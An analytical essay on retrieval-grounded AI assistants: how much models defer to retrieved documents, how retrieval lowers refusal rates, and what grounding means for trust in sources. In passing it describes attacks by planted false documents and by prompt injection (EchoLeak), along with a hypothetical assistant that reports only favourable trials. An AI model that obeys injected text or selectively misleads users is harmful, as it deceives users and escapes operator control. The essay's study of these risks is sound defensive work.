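If a model's confidence in its own answer rises from 20% to 90%, the formula predicts that it will follow the document about 32 percentage points less often (0.45 × 70). In the subject where confidence mattered least, the drop would be only 7 points. Relying on a document more when unsure is sensible, but a model can also be confident because an answer was correct for years. An operator who has just changed a dosing limit needs the model to abandon that kind of answer.

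*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the text they were given when the facts change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted this better than how well known it was. Operators often adopt retrieval to keep changing facts up to date, but it may work least well for those facts.

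### Why deference works both ways

An operator could make a model defer less to its documents. Wu and colleagues had a model answer with and without the document, scored each answer by the model's confidence relative to its usual confidence in that situation, and kept the higher-scoring one. GPT-4o then followed wrong documents about 21% of the time, down from 61%. But it also kept its own wrong answer over a correct document about 17% of the time, up from 4%.

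Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the documents are wrong. The table below uses those rates to estimate the errors in 100 conflicts where either the document or the model's memory is right:

| | Document wrong in 5 conflicts | Document wrong in 50 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as it was | 7 errors | 32 errors |
| GPT-4o with the adjustment | 17 errors | 19 errors |

The adjustment would more than double the errors with a carefully maintained formulary, but cut them by about two-fifths with an unreliable set of web pages. The two versions make the same number of errors when the document is wrong in about a quarter of conflicts. ClashEval made the document wrong in half of conflicts, far more often than it would be in most real collections, so its overall accuracy scores favour the version that follows documents less often.

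Operators can also use the prompt to change how much a model defers to retrieved documents. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to stick strictly to the document, it followed the document more than when they told it to use its judgment. The fictional hospital could reasonably use the strict instruction for its pharmacy's folder and the looser one for web pages. But if someone planted a false dose in the pharmacy's folder, the strict instruction would also make the model more likely to repeat it.

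This tradeoff persists in newer models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that required its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was given plausible text contradicting that knowledge. This fits the DenialRAG results, in which a single planted document misled GPT-5.2 more often than it did the older GPT-4o.

The same paper helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about how readily models give up their own answers. In one, researchers changed only a name in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In another, researchers supplied a fluent passage written to support the false answer, and models followed it 96% of the time. An operator can make a correction more effective by having the pharmacy write a full explanation of a new limit instead of just replacing a number, but someone who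 plants a false document can use the same technique.

Operators may not be able to control a model reliably by adjusting its internal workings either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on components that seemed to favour either the document or the model's memory. Some switched roles when the conflict between the two changed only slightly.

### Harmful requests and harmless documents

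Controlling a model also means getting it to refuse certain requests. Answering from a carefully chosen collection does not necessarily make a model safer than answering from memory. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe responses markedly more often with retrieval.

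The researchers then separated the cases by whether two AI judges had found harmful answers in the passages. These are the rates of unsafe responses for five of the models:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B (v0.2) | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
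| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents raised the rates of unsafe responses most, but only about 5% of the questions led to any being retrieved. As a result, 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses came with documents that the judges considered harmless. Gemma's low rates are misleading, because it was poor at using documents and declined 22% of innocent questions.

In some cases, models misused harmless information. One turned a passage about countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, models added harmful details from their training, although they had been told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly to blame, because it mostly teaches models to refuse direct requests, and a request to summarise sources looks different.

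A later study supports only part of this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open models 346 harmful questions and controlled which documents came with them. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6% of the questions. The figure was 41% when a document contained the answer, 4% when the documents covered the same subject but lacked the answer, and close to zero when they were unrelated.

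All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the documents contained the answer. Related documents without the answer made only Qwen2.5 clearly less safe, and one other model slightly less safe. How much harmless documents reduce safety therefore seems to depend on the model. Prompt length alone can't explain the reduction, because unrelated documents made every model safer. However, many of the refusals with unrelated documents only cited the missing information, which doesn't show that the model recognised the request as dangerous.

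### Search agents

Agents that choose their own searches show a similar decline. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the agent software.

Safety instructions in the prompt had mixed results, although the researchers concluded that they fail to prevent the decline. On the same requests, the instructions raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 61% to 82% in one web agent, which matched its rate without retrieval, but had no effect on a Mistral model in another.

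Even a page that warns against something can make a model more likely to help with it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models a web page along with each harmful request and scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with a page on an unrelated subject, and 2.25 with a page that opposed the harmful behaviour, such as a safety warning. The warning pages often lacked the harmful details, which suggests that the pages' subject prompted the models to use information from their training.

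The effect was much weaker in most of the commercial models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, but those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests involving images without tools and 18.1% with them. That test covered tools in general, so it is only indirect evidence about retrieval.

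Retrieval can make a model less safe, but developers can reduce this risk through training. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built from, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that is safe without retrieval will stay safe with it. When the researchers also rewarded safe answers and safe search queries, a model with 7 billion parameters gave over 90% fewer harmful answers, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same.

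### Instructions and evidence in one stream

Markers in the prompt show where the instructions end and the retrieved passages begin, but the model relies only on its training to tell which parts to obey. Well-written database software, by contrast, passes commands and data separately, so a customer's name that looks like a command is still treated as data.

A prompt injection is text in a document that a model treats as an instruction, as in EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Planted falsehoods need different defences. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected instructions doesn't keep false documents out of a collection. A model could ignore every command in the pharmacy's newsletter and still repeat a false dose from it.

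OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules on how much authority retrieved text should have. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives documents and tool outputs no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless the developer or user has told it to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is similar. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the instructions are there but not simply obey them. It should also judge how reliable the source is.

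These rules make sense for evidence but complicate the claim that operators can steer a model through its documents. Suppose the hospital's policy folder contains the rule "Refer questions about children's doses to the duty pharmacist." An assistant that treats this as information might mention the rule and still answer the question. The hospital could tell the assistant to follow every policy in the folder, but then anyone who could edit the folder could give the assistant orders. It would be safer to put the few rules that govern the assistant's behaviour in the developer's instructions and use the folder for facts.

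Models don't always follow the developers' rules either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that its own test attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time, and said this was still a meaningful risk. An attacker can send 100 malicious emails for almost nothing, and if each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

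## Does grounding remove the need for trust or move it elsewhere?

Grounding mostly moves trust elsewhere. Evans and colleagues noted in 2021 that retrieving facts from trusted sources "shifts much of the problem of truthfulness to the construction of reliable sources", which they thought might be a helpful way to divide the problem. A critic could object to this shift, because someone who doubted the model must now trust the documents' authors, their publishers, the ranking system and the people who run the index. That person must still trust the model too, because it selects and rewords passages.

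### Who a grounded answer depends on

The objection is partly right, but it overlooks how much a model's memory already depends on other people:

| Party | Answer from memory | Grounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Countless writers of training text, whom nobody can pick out afterwards | Usually a few, and the links identify some of them |
| Publishers | Changes made after training have no effect | A change today can alter an answer tomorrow |
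| Ranking system | Plays no part | Decides which passages the model reads |
| Index administrators | Play no part | Decide which files go in, who can edit them and when old ones come out |
| Model | Recalls facts and writes the answer | Selects, combines and rewords passages, and may still use its memory |

Users already depended on authors, and grounding makes some of those authors visible. It also makes users depend on the ranking system and the index administrators. For example, Claude almost stopped citing two Russian state outlets before Latvia's 2026 election. Voters had no part in whatever change caused this and probably didn't notice.

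The evidence is strongest for the claim that users still depend on the model. Even with the right document in the prompt, the best model in Google's tests failed on about a quarter of the requests. A user who opens a cited page and finds the fact there no longer has to trust the model's wording of it, but still has to trust that the search and the model didn't leave out something important.

### Relying on evidence one can't assess

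The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can't avoid this kind of reliance. They believe far more than they could check, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. In the usual case Hardwig described, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons concern A's competence, so they add nothing to the case for the claim. A chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

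Suppose a nurse at the fictional hospital confirms that the 2026 formulary limits melovadine to 3,000 mg a day. The nurse now knows what the pharmacists wrote, but the evidence that the dose is safe comes from clinical trials that the nurse may not be trained to assess. Hardwig observed that even in research "most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority". One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was calculated.

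Asking a second expert about the first doesn't end the dependence either. In Hardwig's words, it has "only extended and refined this reliance". Digital signatures and citation audits give a reader better reasons to trust a source, but the reader still depends on it. Leaving people dependent on others is therefore not in itself an objection to grounding. Grounding's advantage over a model's memory is that an investigator can try to trace the chain of sources to its end, although a chain of pages that copy one another may lead to nobody who has any evidence.

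Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts, and that a patient should not read up on an illness and then make their own diagnosis. A citation that links to a medical trial may encourage readers to do that. A link to a guideline from a competent medical body would serve most of them better. But Hardwig also allowed laypeople to reject an expert who is biased or dishonest, and readers can do that only if the answer identifies the expert.

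### How a novice can judge an expert

Hardwig later described trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without being able to assess the subject itself. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could help, and a grounded answer supplies them unevenly:

| Evidence about an expert | What a typical grounded answer provides |
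|---|---|
| How well the expert argues against rivals | The model's paraphrase of the arguments |
| Agreement from other experts | Several links, which may share one origin |
| Credentials and ratings from other experts | The publisher's name, and sometimes the author's |
| Interests and biases | Usually nothing |
| Past record | Usually nothing |

A novice who can't judge the experts' premises may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman treated this as a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warned that a smooth delivery may only reflect practice or coaching. A model can make weak and strong sources sound equally fluent, so its paraphrase can remove useful clues in the original texts.

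Agreement has a more exact treatment. Suppose that experts X and Y both accept a claim *H*. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show that the odds on *H* should then be multiplied by:

P(X accepts *H* | *H* true) / P(X accepts *H* | *H* false) × P(Y accepts *H* | X accepts it, *H* true) / P(Y accepts *H* | X accepts it, *H* false)

Suppose a medical journal's support for a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. A health website then repeats the claim. If the website copies 40% of the journal's claims regardless of whether they are true, the repetition multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and the probability stays at 80%. If a pharmacist at the website instead checks the journal's claims and lets through 60% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones, the repetition multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.15 = 4. The odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

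The website therefore adds no evidence if it is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one, even if it doesn't copy everything. Goldman called such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". A source can still add evidence without being fully independent, as the pharmacist did after starting from the journal's claim. A small group of reliable and fairly independent experts can outweigh a much larger group that repeats what its leaders say.

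Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement can sometimes count as evidence even when the sources aren't independent, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A plausible example is an editor who can't evaluate a trial but is good at choosing which laboratories to rely on. When that editor reprints a result, readers learn something about the laboratory's reliability. Either way, readers need to know how each page came to make its claim, which a row of links doesn't show.

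Information about a source's interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found that among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An assistant that cites a drug trial could say who paid for it, which would probably help a reader more than an extra citation.

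Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence for deciding whom to trust. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Retrieval allows such a record to be built for each source. A hospital that logs its assistant's citations could later count how often answers based on each file turned out to be wrong. If the assistant answered from memory, the hospital could score only the model as a whole.

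Some doubt that novices can use such evidence well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether trying to choose between disagreeing experts reliably leads to better justified judgments. If this doubt is correct, most readers will do better with a source that someone competent has already chosen than with more information about competing sources.

### One answer or many sources

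Search researchers had a similar disagreement shortly before chatbots became popular. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a proposal by four Google researchers, argued that people want an expert's answer but search engines give them a list of documents. Language models could write the answer, but the paper called them "dilettantes" because they couldn't support what they wrote by pointing to documents.

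Metzler and colleagues wanted to replace the search index with a single model that had learned both the documents' contents and their identifiers, and would answer and cite from its own weights. Current assistants give the kind of answer they hoped for but still retrieve documents from an index. This is better for trust because an administrator can inspect an index and delete one bad file, whereas the proposed model would have combined the documents, the ranking and the writing in one set of weights.

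In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) objected that a single answer hides the range of sources and makes it harder for people to learn about a subject as they search. They imagined a tenant asking who can help prevent an eviction. The relevant pages come from governments, charities and predatory companies. A list of search results gives the tenant a chance to see that these are different kinds of organisation, while a single answer might combine their advice and link to only one or two.

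In another of their examples, an American asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The right number depends on the person's insurer or hospital, which they may not realise. An answer could give a real number, cite a page that contains it, and still be useless to them. Search results would at least show the names of several organisations.

Part of this critique is out of date. Shah and Bender thought language models could not reason and might invent digits that looked like a phone number. Current assistants can reason, retrieve real pages and ask which insurer the caller has. But the objection about the range of options still applies, because an accurate and well-cited answer can steer a tenant towards one organisation when a dozen could help.

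A list also protects people less than the examples suggest, since a company ranks the list too, and many users don't explore it. Pew found that people usually didn't click any result, even on pages without an AI summary, though they may have learned something from the titles and extracts. The two papers also have more in common than their dispute suggests. Metzler and colleagues wanted answers to cover several perspectives and to state whether a source was the original one. Shah and Bender wanted search systems to show sources prominently and help users compare them. A short answer above a varied list of named sources would partly meet both goals.

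### When moving trust is an improvement

People have always depended on others for most of what they know, so moving trust to people who deserve it more can be progress. In the hospital example, a nurse who asks an ungrounded chatbot about melovadine depends on a mixture of unknown texts, while a nurse who uses the formulary depends on four named pharmacists with training and professional duties. If the pharmacists have made a mistake, the nurse can phone them, the hospital can hold them responsible, and they can correct the file more easily than anyone could correct a false memory in a model's weights.

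The same reply is weaker for the open web. A page's author may be anonymous, users normally can't find out why a search system ranked the page first, and they may have nobody to hold responsible. Evans and colleagues would not penalise an AI system that had good reasons to believe a misleading source. If it had none, responsibility returns to the developer or whoever the system was working for. That is fair in principle, but a company could always argue that the page looked reliable, while the page's author remains impossible to find.

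### How good the sources have to be

A simple model shows when the move pays off. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence the model receives is sound. The model answers correctly with probability *u* when the evidence is sound, *e* when it is bad, and *p* when it answers from memory. Grounded accuracy is then:

*qu* + (1 − *q*)*e*

Grounding helps when this is greater than *p*. Provided that *u* is greater than *e*, rearranging gives:

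*q* > (*p* − *e*) / (*u* − *e*)

For a model with *p* = 0.70, *u* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.20, the threshold is 0.50 / 0.75, or two thirds. If the evidence is sound 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%. If it is sound half the time, accuracy falls to 57.5%. The threshold changes considerably with the model and the questions:

| Situation | *p* | *u* | *e* | Evidence must be sound more than |
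|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 67% of the time |
| Model with a better memory | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 93% of the time |
| Model that resists bad evidence better | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 44% of the time |
| Private facts the model can only guess | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 7% of the time |

As models remember more, retrieved documents have to be better to be worth using. For well-known facts, retrieval may not help. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Google queries, GPT-4o answered more accurately from memory than with documents retrieved from an ordinary, unpoisoned collection. Grounding is most useful for facts the model couldn't have learned, such as a hospital's own rules.

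The value of *q* is an average over all questions, but an attacker can target specific ones. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 questions and finds sound evidence for 950. With the original example's figures, the assistant would answer about 91% correctly, compared with 70% from memory. But suppose 20 of the other 50 questions are about melovadine, and an attacker has planted false documents for all of them. The assistant would get about 4 of those 20 right, compared with 14 from memory, and the overall score would not reveal this.

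The test also counts each question once, whereas attackers prefer questions that many people ask. If staff asked each of the 20 melovadine questions 50 times and every other question once, the assistant would have sound evidence for only 950 of the 1,980 questions asked, or 48%. Grounding would then make its answers worse overall. An attacker can also wait until the hospital has finished testing. An operator therefore needs to estimate *q* separately for questions whose answers somebody would profit from corrupting, and to keep checking it.

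### Truthful statements and honest systems

Even a perfect collection of documents would not settle whether grounding is a form of alignment. Evans and colleagues call a system aligned if its goals match those of the person it works for. They describe an AI system that never states a falsehood and whose goal is to maximise its owner's bank balance. It could steal from other people's accounts, against its owner's wishes, and still be truthful. Grounding this system in excellent documents would improve what it told people about banking but would not change its goal.

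Grounding doesn't reveal what a model believes, if it believes anything, or why it chose its evidence. An assistant built to promote melovadine could search only for favourable trials and report each one accurately. Citations mainly help a system be what Evans and colleagues call narrowly truthful, meaning that it avoids falsehoods. They call a system broadly truthful if it also meets other standards, such as not misleading people with true statements.

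Evans and colleagues also distinguish explaining why a claim is reasonable to believe from explaining how the system came to believe it. "I found it on Wikipedia" does the second. Unless someone has tested what influenced the answer, a citation is only a reason to believe the claim, even though it looks like an explanation of how the system came to believe it.

Even if a model were proven honest, an organisation could still use it to deceive people. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that coworkers know is false. A grounded assistant could be in the same position if its operator knowingly filled the index with false documents and the model reported them honestly.

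Users could try to uncover one-sided evidence by questioning a truthful system about its earlier answers, a method that Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. For example, a nurse could ask the assistant whether a day of independent research would change the nurse's mind about melovadine. If the assistant had found eight unfavourable trials and left them out, it could not truthfully say no, but it might say no without lying if its search had never found them.

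Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, takes the opposing view in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argues that falsehoods a model could have avoided are "a central example of an alignment failure", so reducing them is alignment work. The two positions are compatible if grounding counts as a way to oversee a model's statements, though grounding is much weaker evidence about the model's goals.

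### Who decides which sources count

Anyone who wants grounded answers to be reliable has to decide which sources are reliable, and that gives them power over what other people believe. Evans and colleagues considered the closely related danger that political interests could capture the institutions that judge whether AI statements are true. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would become precedents or shape the AI systems that make later rulings. A mistaken view could also become fixed without anyone intending it.

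Evans and colleagues proposed letting AI systems express almost any view if they add suitable caveats. An assistant could then disagree with the official judgment and say that it was doing so. This safeguard works less well for lists of approved sources. If an administrator removes a dissenting journal from the index, the model may have no information about the dissent to include in a caveat, and users who don't know about the omission can't object to it.

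Having several bodies judge truthfulness would make it harder for one group to control them all, but Evans and colleagues point out that it also gives interested parties more bodies to capture. They suggest decentralised alternatives modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, where many people contribute to each decision. However, anyone who can help maintain an open list of sources can also try to manipulate it.

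Competition between AI companies may not solve the problem. Evans and colleagues expect the market to supply too little truthfulness, partly because customers can't detect every violation and so can't choose the companies that avoid them. A missing source is particularly hard to detect. Companies could help by publishing which sources they exclude and why, and by giving publishers a way to appeal. Shah and Bender go further, calling for democratic governance of search systems, although they don't explain how it would work.

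The people who choose sources may also become more important. Evans and colleagues expected AI systems to eventually write most of the text on the web, which would make it harder to filter pages for accuracy. Developers would then have more reason to use a short list of approved publishers, and a place on that list would be worth more to anyone who wanted to influence the answers.
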